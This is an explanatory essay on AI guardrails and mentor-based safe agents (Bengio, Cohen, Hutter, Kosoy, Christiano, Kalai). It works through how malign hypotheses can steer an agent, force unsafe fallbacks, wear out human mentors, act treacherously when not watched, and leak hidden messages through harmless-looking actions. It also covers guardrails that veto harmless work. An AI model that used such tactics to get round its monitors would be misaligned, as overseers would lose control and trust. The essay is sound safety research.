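One possible remedy is to ignore the most extreme predictions. Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to move the estimate as far as they liked. The maximum of a list has the lowest possible breakdown point, because one bad entry is enough to raise it. The median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest among the usual averages.

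Harm probabilities can't exceed 1, so what matters for a guardrail is how much weight it takes to push the estimate across the threshold C, and this can depend on the direction. Under the worst-case rule, one theory in the plausible set can push the maximum above C, but the maximum falls below C only if every theory's estimate does. The rule therefore protects against malign theories that underestimate harm but is vulnerable to ones that overestimate it.

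A quantile rule would be less lopsided. It could reject an action only if the theories that give it a harm probability above C together have more than a fraction t of the total weight. If t is 0.5, the rule uses the weighted median. If t is 0.05, malign theories need more than 5 percent of the weight to block an action, and at least 95 percent to get an action approved when all the other theories predict harm. These two thresholds add up to 100 percent for any t.

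This compromise fails when the true theory has too little weight. In the original three-theory case, the true theory has 2 percent of the weight, so a quantile rule with t at 0.05 approves the harmful action. To block it, t would have to be below 0.02, and then a malign theory with 2 percent of the weight could block an acceptable action too. A quantile rule does add up the weights of theories that agree, even if each is too light to enter the plausible set. That helps when many variants of a sound theory predict the same danger, but the rule also adds up the weights of malign theories that agree.

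A trimmed rule would discard the highest estimate in the plausible set and use the next one. In the original case with α at 0.01, it would discard the true theory's estimate of 0.90 and use the malign theory's 0.05, so the guardrail would approve the harmful action. The rule is also easy to get around, because a slightly longer version of a malign program can make nearly the same predictions. If both versions have enough weight to enter the set, discarding one leaves the other.

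Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, proposed a more careful version in the comments under Cohen's post. Her system chooses between two predictions and assumes a known upper limit on the combined weight of all malign hypotheses. It makes a prediction if the hypotheses in favour outweigh those against by more than this limit, or if no remaining hypothesis disagrees. Otherwise it asks the user. Malign hypotheses can't reverse a lead larger than their combined weight, so the system predicts what the benign hypotheses would have predicted on their own.

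With Kosoy's rule adapted to the exchanged three-theory case, the guardrail correctly approves an acceptable action, because the theories that allow it have 98 percent of the weight and the malign theory has 2 percent. In the original case, the malign theory has 60 percent of the weight, so the limit must be at least 0.60. The theories that allow the harmful action lead by 0.96, which is more than 0.60, so the guardrail approves it.

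The margin rule makes this mistake because it follows the majority of the benign theories, and here the benign but mistaken theory outweighs the true one. Kosoy explicitly assumes that a predictor restricted to benign hypotheses is safe. The worst-case rule doesn't need that assumption, because the true theory can overrule mistaken benign theories as well as malign ones. A designer who adopts the margin rule gives up that protection. Kosoy also acknowledges that the limit on malign weight is not easy to set.

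Kalai and colleagues describe a method with a setting that controls the same trade-off. The method draws a candidate output from one of k models at random. It averages the s smallest probabilities that the models give this candidate and divides the result by the average over all k models. It accepts the candidate with probability equal to that ratio. If it rejects R candidates in a row, it abstains.

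When s is 1, only the smallest probability counts. The method's risk is then at most R times that of the safest model, but a single adversarial model can force it to abstain by giving every plausible output a probability of zero. When there are three models and s is 2, one adversary can't force abstention if the two safe models overlap enough. If their overlap is 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical, the chance of abstaining after R tries is at most 0.9 to the power R, or about 35 percent for ten tries and 0.5 percent for fifty.

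The drawback is that safety now requires two safe models instead of one. The bound on abstention also requires s to be more than half of the models. A true theory with 2 percent of the posterior weight lacks that majority, so the result does not show how to protect that theory while preventing forced abstention.

### Steering by removing alternatives

Demski's system makes one prediction at a time, so a malign hypothesis in it can only agree with that prediction or block it. An agent usually has several possible actions, and blocking some of them changes which one it takes.

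Suppose a warehouse robot has four ways to move a pallet and takes the most useful one that the guardrail allows. The harm threshold C is 0.01. All four pass under the true theory, but a malign theory in the plausible set gives three of them a high harm probability.

| Action | Usefulness | True harm probability | Malign theory's harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 10 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
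| Side aisle | 9 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| Two smaller loads | 7 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Loading bay | 4 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Without the malign theory, the robot takes the main aisle. Adding the theory leaves the loading bay as the only action that passes the guardrail, so the robot goes that way. The true theory also allows the loading bay, so the malign theory has not led the guardrail to approve an action that the true theory would block. But the robot now does less useful work at nine times the risk.

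The chance of at least one harmful event in 100 trips rises from 9.5 percent (1 − 0.999^100) to 59.5 percent (1 − 0.991^100). The malign theory loses no weight relative to the true theory during these trips, because the two theories agree about the loading bay and the robot never tries the other routes, where they disagree.

Bengio expects an improbable theory in the plausible set only to make the system more cautious. The guardrail does reject more actions, but that doesn't always reduce the risk. Even random vetoes could raise it here. If they left one of the four actions available on each trip, the average risk per trip would be 0.00325, and the chance of harm over 100 trips would be about 28 percent. Deliberate steering roughly doubles that. Random vetoes could reduce the risk in a warehouse where the most useful route is the most dangerous one, whereas a malign theory's vetoes can be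 tailored to the situation.

None of this violates the bound on harm. If every action carries a risk of exactly 0.01, the chance of harm over 100 trips is 63 percent, so the threshold never guaranteed a lower chance than that. Steering raises the system's risk from well below the bound to near it.

A designer can prepare for this by assuming that every action will be as risky as C allows. To keep the chance of harm over 100 trips below 10 percent, C has to be about 0.00105. The loading bay and the side aisle then fail the check even without a malign theory, and steering the robot between the remaining two actions can't raise the risk. But the robot can't use the side aisle even when it has a good reason to, and theories that predict a harm probability of only 0.002 can now block an action.

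Steering also depends on what the agent proposes, because monotonicity means a malign theory can remove actions but never add one. If the agent never proposed the loading bay and the fallback was safe, the malign theory could make the robot less useful but hardly more dangerous.

Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on this sort of influence for their method. However the adversarial models behave, the final output is equivalent to choosing one of R samples drawn from the safe models or abstaining. This limits the adversary's influence to at most log2(R + 1) bits per output, which is two bits when R is 3. The limit exists because the method stops after R tries.

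In Bengio and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the agent draws only from the actions the guardrail allows, so it doesn't run out of tries as long as one action passes. Suppose the robot picks actions at random, with a 5 percent chance of choosing the loading bay. If the malign theory blocks the other three actions, the robot chooses the loading bay every time.

A cap on the number of tries would limit this. If the robot could make three random proposals before using its fallback, it would propose the loading bay at least once on only about 14 percent of trips and use the fallback on the other 86 percent. The cap would therefore make the robot abstain on most of the trips where it would otherwise be steered, which is an improvement only if the fallback is safe.

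The limit that Kalai and colleagues prove also applies to each output separately, and they warn that leaked information can accumulate over repeated use. Information can accumulate over the robot's decisions in the same way. If a malign theory can choose between four actions and the fallback, it can send about 2.3 bits per decision, or 232 bits over 100 decisions. Someone watching the robot's movements could read a 29-character message from them, even if every movement was harmless.

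### Effects outside the definition of harm

Lowering C limits steering only toward effects that count as harm. Suppose a purchasing agent chooses from ten suppliers, one of which sells its customers' data, and the designer has defined harm as a large financial loss. If a malign theory predicts large losses with the other nine, every order goes to the supplier that sells data. The true theory may predict the data sale with complete confidence and still allow the purchase, even with C set to a millionth, because the sale doesn't count as harm.

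Steering can greatly increase the chance of a side effect that the agent would otherwise rarely cause. Suppose each proposal independently has a 1 percent chance of an unwanted side effect that the definition omits. If a malign theory can choose among ten proposals, at least one of them will have the side effect about 9.6 percent of the time, so steering can make the side effect almost ten times as common.

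The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe has a partial defence, because each theory has its own interpretation of harm. If selling data counts as harm under one theory in the plausible set, that theory can block that supplier. The malign theory still blocks the other nine, so the agent has no supplier left and must use its fallback. A broader interpretation of harm therefore reduces steering but causes more rejections.

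The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design predicts the probability of specific harms, which makes the choice of those harms more important. Some harms are also hard to attribute to any one action. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a list of unsafe outputs can't capture societal harms or harms that arise from several interactions. For instance, if the agent's company gives all its orders to one supplier, each order may be harmless, but together they make the company dependent on that supplier.

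### When the guardrail rejects everything

If a malign theory blocks every proposed action, the system uses its fallback. The bound on harm covers only actions that passed the check, and the fallback may never have been checked. A malign theory can then cause harm well above the threshold by forcing the system to use the fallback.

Suppose a self-driving car is about to hit an obstacle. The true probability of harm is 0.002 if it brakes and 0.004 if it steers around the obstacle, so both actions are acceptable under a threshold C of 0.01. If the guardrail blocks both, the car hands control to a passenger who isn't paying attention, and the true probability of harm is 0.3. One theory that predicts harm from both braking and steering is enough to cause this, raising the risk to thirty times the threshold even though the guardrail has approved no harmful action.

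Demski gives a similar example, in which a malign hypothesis makes a self-driving car ask for feedback just when it needs to swerve. He considers this the most serious problem with the consensus algorithm. Malign hypotheses can determine when the system stops to ask, and asking always affects the world in some way. A malign hypothesis could match the others for years and differ only when a delay would be disastrous.

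Kosoy's proposal relies on the opposite assumption, that asking the user instead of making a prediction never turns safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour. She says people can and should question this. Bengio and colleagues' simulations can't show whether the assumption holds, because a run ends harmlessly when the guardrail rejects every action. In the Scientist AI design, withholding an output can trigger what Bengio and colleagues call a safe fallback policy, but the designer still has to find a policy that is safe.

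Checking the fallback like any other action does not solve the problem. In the car example, the fallback has a harm probability of 0.3 under the true theory, so the guardrail would reject it too and leave the car with no permitted option, even though something will happen regardless. The designer has to exempt at least one option from the check or compare the options with each other, as rules that weigh the harm of abstaining do.

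A fallback can also be safe for one system but not for many at once. In his exchange with Kosoy, Christiano asked whether waiting and deferring is safe, or whether all the aligned systems might block at the same moment. If a thousand hospital delivery robots share the same prior and data, they assign the same probability to each theory, so a theory that stops one could stop them all. One robot stopped in a corridor is a nuisance, but people could die if all of them stopped during an emergency. Testing the fallback on a single robot would not reveal this risk.

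## Proofs and counterexamples when the system can ask a mentor

A competent person who is ready to take over is a better fallback than a passenger who isn't paying attention, partly because the system can learn from what the person does. Any theory that predicted a different action loses weight, so deferring to the person after a veto can remove the theory behind the veto from the plausible set.

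Researchers call such a person a mentor or a demonstrator. Michael Cohen and his co-authors have published proofs about two systems that use a mentor. The first pursues reward and can hand a decision to the mentor, while the second only imitates the mentor.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. Its theories are world-models, which predict the next observation and reward from the history so far and the agent's action. The agent adds world-models to its plausible set in order of posterior weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β, such as 95 percent. Raising β toward 1 admits more models, as lowering α does for the guardrail.

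The agent then compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in every situation. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward under every world-model in the set and keeps the lowest figure. It follows the policy whose lowest figure is highest. The agent uses no harm threshold, so a bad outcome counts against a policy only by lowering the reward that some world-model predicts.

Before acting, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose the action. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were correct. The mentor chooses if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case reward is zero, which happens when every available policy earns nothing under at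 least one world-model in the set.

The mentor acts instead of giving permission because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, a mentor might not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to a critical failure, even if the mentor could be trusted never to carry out that sequence.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. With high probability, the agent never causes such an event for the first time. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The guarantee is:

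probability ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

The proof uses a false world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Here w is the true model's prior weight, and c is the false model's prior weight divided by w.

Until the event happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at c. For the reason given in the guardrail proofs, the true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, so the false model's weight is unlikely to fall far either. If β is close enough to 1, the false model stays in the set. Any policy whose next action causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or defers.

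The false model in this proof is a superstition, like the one about the valve. The theorem holds because the agent heeds superstitions about anything new, so the same alarmist theories that make the guardrail overcautious make this agent safe. The designer doesn't need to define harm. If no order has ever gone to the supplier that sells customers' data, the agent probably won't place the first one, even if nobody thought to forbid it. But the agent is also cautious about harmless new actions, so it waits for the mentor to open the valve.

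The result requires the set of world-models to contain a superstition about each event of interest. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. The required β is also higher for more complicated events. Suppose w is 0.1 and describing the event adds ten bits to the program, so that c is about 1/1,000. For 95 percent confidence, β must then be about 0.999995. If describing the event adds 100 bits instead, 1 − β must be about 4 × 10^-33.

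Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of deferring approaches zero over time and that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Roughly, every world-model either loses its weight or comes to agree with the true one about the results of the actions that the agent and mentor actually take. After that, the mentor rarely looks much better than the agent's own plan.

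In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. However close β is to 1, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. It can therefore improve on the mentor, as long as it does so using actions with a precedent.

Neither long-run result includes a bound on how long it takes to hold. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. They explain that total lost reward can't be bounded in general because an environment can contain traps, mistakes the agent can never recover from.

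### Steering the pessimistic agent

In the proof, if a policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent either prefers another action or defers to the mentor. A malign world-model that predicts zero reward for everything can only cause deferral. It also loses all its weight at the next step, because Cohen and Hutter assume the true reward is always above zero. But a malign world-model that predicts zero reward for every action except one can steer the agent toward that action.

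Suppose a warehouse robot chooses actions based only on its next reward. The true world-model has a weight of 0.98, a malign one has 0.02, and β is 0.99, so both are in the set. The malign model has predicted every reward correctly so far, but from today it predicts zero reward in both aisles.

| Route | True reward | Malign model's prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
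| Side aisle | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Loading bay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot takes the loading bay, which has the best worst case, unless it defers to the mentor. Suppose it already knows that the mentor always uses the main aisle. When it draws the true world-model, the mentor's expected reward is 0.9, which is 0.4 above the loading bay's worst case. The robot defers if this gap exceeds a random margin. One margin that Cohen and Hutter suggest is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so it falls below 0.4 a fifth of the time and the robot defers on about 20 percent of trips.

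At the first deferral, the mentor takes the main aisle and earns 0.9. The malign model assigned that reward zero probability, so it loses all its weight. On average, the malign model controls about four trips before this deferral.

If the loading bay earned 0.88 instead of 0.5, the gap would be 0.02 and the robot would defer on about 1 percent of trips, so the malign model would steer about a hundred trips. If the loading bay earned as much as the mentor's route, the robot would never defer and the malign model could steer it forever. The long-run guarantee would still hold, because it requires only that the agent earn as much reward as the mentor.

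So a single malign world-model can make this agent defer. It can also determine which action the agent takes among those that earn about as much reward as the mentor's, including actions that differ in ways the reward omits.

The result on unprecedented events narrows that choice. If nobody has ever used the loading bay, the set should also contain a superstition under which using it ends all reward. All three routes then have a worst case of zero, and the robot defers. The malign model can steer the robot into the loading bay only if the mentor has already gone there at least once. But the protection covers only the first occurrence. After the mentor has placed one order with the supplier that sells data, a malign model can direct every later order there if the supplier's prices match the others'.

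### Imitating only where the models agree

The system in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, has no reward. Its theories are models of the demonstrator, and each gives the probability that the demonstrator would take each action next. The system forms a plausible set of these models with the same α rule as the guardrail. It then takes each action itself with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the system asks the demonstrator to act.

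Suppose one model gives braking a probability of 0.7 and swerving 0.3, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.3 and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.1.

As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. When a malign model blocks an action, the blocked probability goes to the demonstrator instead of to the remaining actions. This makes steering much weaker than in the earlier example, where a robot that picks the loading bay 5 percent of the time went there on every trip once it was guarded, because a malign theory blocked every other route.

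If the demonstrator goes to the loading bay 5 percent of the time, the imitator goes there on its own with probability 0.05 and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.95. When asked, the demonstrator picks the loading bay 5 percent of the time, so the total probability of going there is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75 percent. In general, no action can become more than twice as likely in one step, and an action the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero.

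The demonstrator acts with probability 0.95 and, when acting, has a 95 percent chance of picking a route that the malign model ruled out. The malign model therefore has about a 90 percent chance of losing all its weight at the first attempt.

Small tilts could still add up over many steps and lead to an event the demonstrator would almost never have caused. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda therefore prove a bound on whole sequences of events. If an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting, provided the true model stays in the plausible set. The bound doesn't require anyone to specify which events are bad. They argue that this kind of bound suits catastrophes, because a rise from one in a billion to 1 percent is more worrying than a rise from 1 to 2 percent.

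The bound is very loose. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true model, an α of 0.01 and 100 steps, the formula gives a figure below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10^-7,400. The theorem shows that a limit exists, but it doesn't certify any system someone might build. When Christiano asked about a closely related bound, Cohen was 75 percent confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique and not in the algorithm.

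The bound also assumes that an action has the same effects no matter who chose it. A commenter on Cohen's post objected that a user taking an action and an AI taking it are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

The result on questions limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over the system's whole lifetime:

expected sum of (query probability)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

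A is the number of actions, and w is the true model's prior weight. Because the sum of the cubed query probabilities is finite, questions must become rarer, but they needn't stop. If the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the system would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

A toy example in the paper shows how far practice can be from the bound. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow the mix the client wants. The imitator considers about half a million models of the demonstrator, and α is 10^-14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run, about 4 percent of the roughly 12,300 recommendations,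 and no client quit.

If every model started with the same weight, the formula would guarantee only that the sum of cubes in this example is at most about 2 × 10^50. The actual number of questions was small because most of the models made ordinary mistakes that the answers soon exposed. None of the models was malign, so the example doesn't test how many questions malign models could force.

The paper describes the difficult case, in which many models of similar weight almost always agree with the true one, but one of them disagrees at the first step, another at the second, and so on. Each answer then removes only one model, so the true model gains very little weight. If half the models confidently predicted one action and half another, a single answer would nearly double the true model's weight. The paper suggests starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision, so that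 the true model has more weight when the imitator takes over, but acknowledges that this won't help if most models behave alike throughout that period.

### Hypotheses that take turns

Christiano raised the same difficulty under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, using the ten-hypothesis case described earlier. The general case has N hypotheses and N decisions, and on each decision one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The dissenting hypothesis is right on only one decision.

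A version with four hypotheses shows what each answer achieves. Suppose C is the true hypothesis and each hypothesis makes a definite prediction, so one wrong prediction eliminates it.

| Decision | Hypothesis that disagrees with the rest | Hypotheses the answer eliminates | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B, C, D |
| 2 | B | B | C, D |
| 3 | C | D | C |
| 4 | D, already eliminated | No question needed | C |

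The system asks three questions. It can't safely skip the first one, because if all four hypotheses start out equally likely, there is a one-in-four chance that the lone dissenting hypothesis is true and the majority's action is catastrophic. The system would also need three questions if D were true, but only two if B were true and one if A were true.

In general, the system may need N − 1 questions. Cohen accepted Christiano's conclusion that the number of questions scales inversely with the true hypothesis's prior weight, and added that his own proven bound was worse.

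Learning theorists usually hope that the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of one over the prior. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of about one in a thousand, ten answers are enough when each eliminates half of the remaining weight. If the bad hypotheses make their errors one at a time, the system may need nearly a thousand answers. Christiano guessed that the correct model of a human has a prior weight below 2^(−10^14), and the number of questions would then have about 30 trillion digits.

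Kosoy replied with a count for her margin rule, under which the system asks the user unless one prediction leads by more than the greatest possible malign weight or no remaining hypothesis disagrees. She calls that limit on malign weight ε, and she assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. In her notation, δ is a prior weight, not the failure probability that it stands for in the guardrail proofs. The system discards every hypothesis lighter than δ at the start. The number of questions is then roughly

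log(1/ε) + ε/δ

The first term covers the early questions, when the remaining hypotheses have much more weight than ε. The system asks only if the two sides are within ε of each other, so the weight is split almost evenly and each answer eliminates about half of it. The second term covers the questions after the remaining weight has fallen to about ε. Each answer might then eliminate only one hypothesis, but each hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so at most about ε/δ are left.

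Suppose ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. Halving the weight until it reaches 0.01 takes about 7 questions, and the 10 hypotheses that could remain take about 10 more, for a total of about 17. A stricter count that allows for slightly uneven splits gives a maximum of 19. Without a limit on malign weight, there could be a thousand hypotheses as heavy as the true one, and the system might need 999 questions.

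The rule saves no questions when malign hypotheses hold most of the weight. In the case with four hypotheses, three are malign, so ε is 0.75 and δ is 0.25. The ratio ε/δ is 3, which is also the number of questions the system may need to ask the mentor.

The ratio ε/δ is the maximum number of malign hypotheses that could each have as much weight as the true one. It is only an upper limit on the number of questions needed in the second period, because the malign weight may be concentrated in fewer hypotheses. A single malign hypothesis with ten times the true one's weight takes one question to eliminate, whereas ten that each have the same weight as the true one can take ten questions. Cohen made this point to Christiano, who thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was 2^100 or more.

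Kosoy's count depends on the safety assumptions described earlier, including that asking the user is always safe. Kosoy also assumes that the designer knows valid values for both δ and ε, that there are only two possible predictions, that every hypothesis is deterministic, and that the system outputs the most likely prediction. Kosoy regards the last three as technical simplifications.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for deterministic humans. For humans whose choices are partly random, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, because a malign hypothesis could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making a plainly wrong prediction.

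Small shifts in probability are hard to detect. If the human picks an action half the time and a malign hypothesis assigns it a probability of 60 percent, it takes about 150 answers on average to cut that hypothesis's weight by a factor of 20 relative to the true one. If the malign hypothesis assigns it 55 percent, it takes about 600.

Kosoy's algorithm also requires more computation, because it has to compare many hypotheses. Christiano suspected that efficient algorithms mostly run one hypothesis at a time, and he estimated that comparing many would multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy thought that an efficient algorithm could probably consider several plausible hypotheses, but she had no complete design for one.

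Cohen replied that the N-question case does not describe how learning begins. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, he argued, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the true one will have predicted something else. The true hypothesis then gains weight exponentially. The slow phase starts only when the remaining rivals can all predict correctly but err on purpose, each at a different time. By then, the true hypothesis's weight depends on how it compares with the treacherous ones rather than on its tiny original prior.

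For example, suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^-40 and the treacherous hypotheses together have ten times that weight. If the number of questions grew as one over the prior, the system would need to ask about a trillion. If Cohen is right, about 40 answers would eliminate the incompetent hypotheses and about ten more would deal with the treacherous ones. As in Kosoy's count, the total is a logarithm plus a ratio.

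Christiano accepted that learning would be logarithmic for a while but objected that the published theorem didn't prove this, so anyone relying on logarithmic learning would need another proof. Cohen agreed. He feared that a formal version might only restate his informal argument in symbols and label it an assumption.

They also disagreed about whether treacherous hypotheses would take turns erring. Cohen expected many of them to err at similar times, since some decisions matter more than others. One question can then expose every hypothesis that errs on the same decision. No single hypothesis gains by erring at a less important moment to help the others exhaust the human's patience.

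Christiano replied that competent hypotheses would avoid treachery when the system was likely to ask the mentor. He argued that with a billion such hypotheses and a limit of a billion questions, the system would lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity for treachery allowed. Cohen answered that the system doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because it asks whenever any hypothesis in the set disagrees.

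Cohen's answer is right for a system that always asks, since any dissent is then noticed as long as the true hypothesis is in the set. But it doesn't limit the total number of questions, and Christiano's figures assume that the human stops answering after a billion. Cohen saw a related weakness, that treacherous hypotheses might be most likely to succeed if their treachery came only after the operators, tired of questions, had quietly raised α. A higher α could remove the true hypothesis from the set, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

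### When nobody answers

A guardrail without a mentor has no equivalent of these counts. With the same four hypotheses, a guardrail that rejects any disputed action would reject the action in all four decisions and eliminate no hypotheses. If the same decisions came up a hundred times, it would reject 400 actions. With a mentor, the system would ask at most three questions and then act correctly.

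Christiano notes in *Handling adversarial errors*, an Arbital essay from his series on AI control, that to prove a limit on a learner's mistakes, the designer has to give the learner feedback when it makes one. A veto can prevent that feedback. The superstition about the valve keeps its weight no matter how much other data arrives, so its veto is permanent unless someone outside the system opens the valve.

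The designer might ask a person to review only a sample of the rejections. In an example from Christiano's essay, a random 1 percent of decisions receive feedback, so one mistake in the theory corresponds, on average, to 99 bad decisions without feedback followed by one with it. If a guardrail's rejections were reviewed at that rate, ten malign theories that took turns could block about a thousand harmless actions before the reviews eliminated them.

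The review also has to produce the right evidence. In the imitation system, the hypotheses are about the demonstrator, so anything the demonstrator does tests them. A guardrail's theories are about the world, so a reviewer's opinion may not test them. Suppose a false theory predicts that opening a valve will cause an explosion. A reviewer's statement that the valve is safe counts against the theory only if the theory made that statement less likely. If the reviewer opens the valve and nothing explodes, that refutes the theory.

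For the same reason, Cohen and Hutter's mentor doesn't end every permanent veto. If the mentor never opens the valve, the superstition about it can last forever, and the agent will probably never open it either. This doesn't count against their agent, because they compare its performance with the mentor's, and the mentor doesn't open the valve.

The proofs also assume that the mentor acts as soon as the system asks. This is harder to arrange with many systems, which is part of Christiano's worry that all the aligned systems might block at the same moment. In the restaurant example, the imitator asked on about 1.5 percent of steps. If a thousand copies asked at unrelated times, about 15 would need an answer at each step. But if they shared the same posterior and faced the same situations, all thousand would ask at once, and a malign theory could predict perfectly until too few mentors were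 available.

If the systems pool their data, one answer from the mentor can eliminate the malign theory from all of them, so the fleet needs no more answers in total than a single system would. But if a thousand cars are all about to hit something, the first answer might come too late.

Kosoy replied to Christiano that people could delegate this problem to AI. They would start with a single AI project that researched how to organise the world, rather than with trillions of robots. With only one system, there would be no fleet to block at once, but the project would have to solve the problem before anyone deployed the robots.

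## Arguments over how probable malign theories are

A malign theory can block actions, steer an agent or wear out a mentor only if it has enough weight to enter the plausible set. If it fits the data as well as the true theory, whether it has enough weight depends on the length of its program relative to the true theory's.

Suppose these two theories share all the weight and α is 0.005. If their programs differ in length by seven bits or less, both theories are in the set. If the malign program is at least eight bits longer, the malign theory drops out and its veto no longer applies. If the true program is at least eight bits longer, the true theory drops out, and the malign theory can lead to a harmful action being approved. The proofs avoid this danger by requiring a much smaller α. For a true program of 100 bits, that α admits rivals up to about 104 bits longer.

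Most of the debate about malign theories concerns ordinary predictors, where a theory needs a substantial share of the weight to change the output. A theory can affect a worst-case guardrail with less weight. If an objection shows that malign theories are a million times less probable than the true one, a penalty of about 20 bits, they hardly matter to an ordinary predictor but can still cause a guardrail that uses the α from the proofs to reject actions.

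The debate is also informal. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page that Demski edits, lists forum posts, and neither side has a proof.

### How a detour can be the shortest program

Mark Xu explains the core of the argument with an invented programming language. It works like Python, except that the programmer has to type every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to do almost anything in the new language is therefore to type each character of "exec" ten times and put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If someone had designed the new language to be safer than Python, its shortest programs would bypass the safety features.

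In the malign case, the detour goes through another universe. Suppose a system has to predict what a certain person will type. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu describes four kinds of program that could do it:

- one that simulates the person and their surroundings
- one that simulates the whole Earth
- one that simulates our universe from its beginning
- one that simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours

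The prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, and a universe may have simpler starting conditions than a planet. Simulating the whole universe may therefore take a shorter program than simulating the Earth. But the program also has to specify where in that universe to find the typing. Researchers call this part of a theory the bridge rule.

The bridge rule can be long. In a universe with 10^22 planets, picking out one takes about 73 bits, and the program still has to pick out a moment, a device and a way of reading it. The fourth program can save some of these bits. Simulators who want to influence decisions would simulate only places where someone makes decisions. If one planet in a billion has such a place, that saves about 30 bits. The program doesn't have to spell out this selection, because the simulators evolve within their universe and choose the places themselves.

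But the program also has to describe the simulators' universe, which makes it longer. Xu estimates the added length using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life and 2 for a way to read the output. He puts the total at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The size of the starting pattern is a guess, since nobody has found one that small that produces intelligent life.

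Xu then argues that if simulators make accurate predictions only for the cases they care about, their theory can give each of those cases a higher probability. They might target only users whose version of the prior gives the simulators' universe an unusually short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion users fit this description, so targeting them gains 20 to 30 bits. Targeting only important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand, gains another 10 bits.

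With these guesses, the extra universe adds 128 bits to the malign program and selection saves 60 to 70, so the program ends up roughly 60 to 70 bits longer than the true one. It would have practically no influence on an ordinary predictor, but it would be within the 104-bit allowance. If the simulators' universe took 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) to specify, the malign program would be far over the allowance.

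Nobody has determined the quantities that would settle how probable malign theories are. A reviewer of Xu's post pointed out that the argument depends on how many short programs contain interested simulators and how many decision-makers those simulators would have to cover. The reviewer wanted at least an attempt at numerical estimates.

### Could simulators reach the output?

To influence a prediction, simulators have to control the part of their universe that the program reads, but they can't observe which part that is. Michael Cohen made this objection in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), and Christiano replied with a story.

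In Christiano's story, a very old civilisation discovers that a tiny Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, could generate its physics. It suspects that it exists inside someone's prior and spends a small fraction of its resources on influencing the predictions made from that prior. It arranges star-sized clumps of matter into patterns, runs high-energy experiments that could never have happened naturally and builds vast numbers of cameras, but never finds out whether any of this works. If a civilisation like this made the attempt only 1 percent of the time, its theory would lose only about 7 bits.

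Cohen replied that intelligence can't reveal a rule that leaves no evidence. In his example, the simulators know everything about their machine except how its 80 instructions affect the output. Each instruction might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, so there are 3^80 possibilities, and guessing the right one takes about 127 bits. He added that sensible agents wouldn't use resources on such a guess. A program whose inhabitants did so would need extra bits to override their judgement.

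Christiano answered that the true theory has the same handicap, because hardly any output rule reads the pixels of one particular camera on Earth. The simulators can ignore the rules they cannot influence and cover many of the others at once. He argued that far more rules would read a signal that a civilisation had designed to be read than would read an ordinary camera. He conceded that the camera has the advantage of existing earlier in history, when there were fewer other things to read, but considered this minor.

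Christiano's comparison is the relevant one because only the difference in length between the malign theory and the true one matters. The 127 bits would put the malign theory outside a 104-bit allowance only if the true theory's bridge rule added no bits. But his claim that beacons take fewer bits to specify than cameras is a judgement rather than the result of a count.

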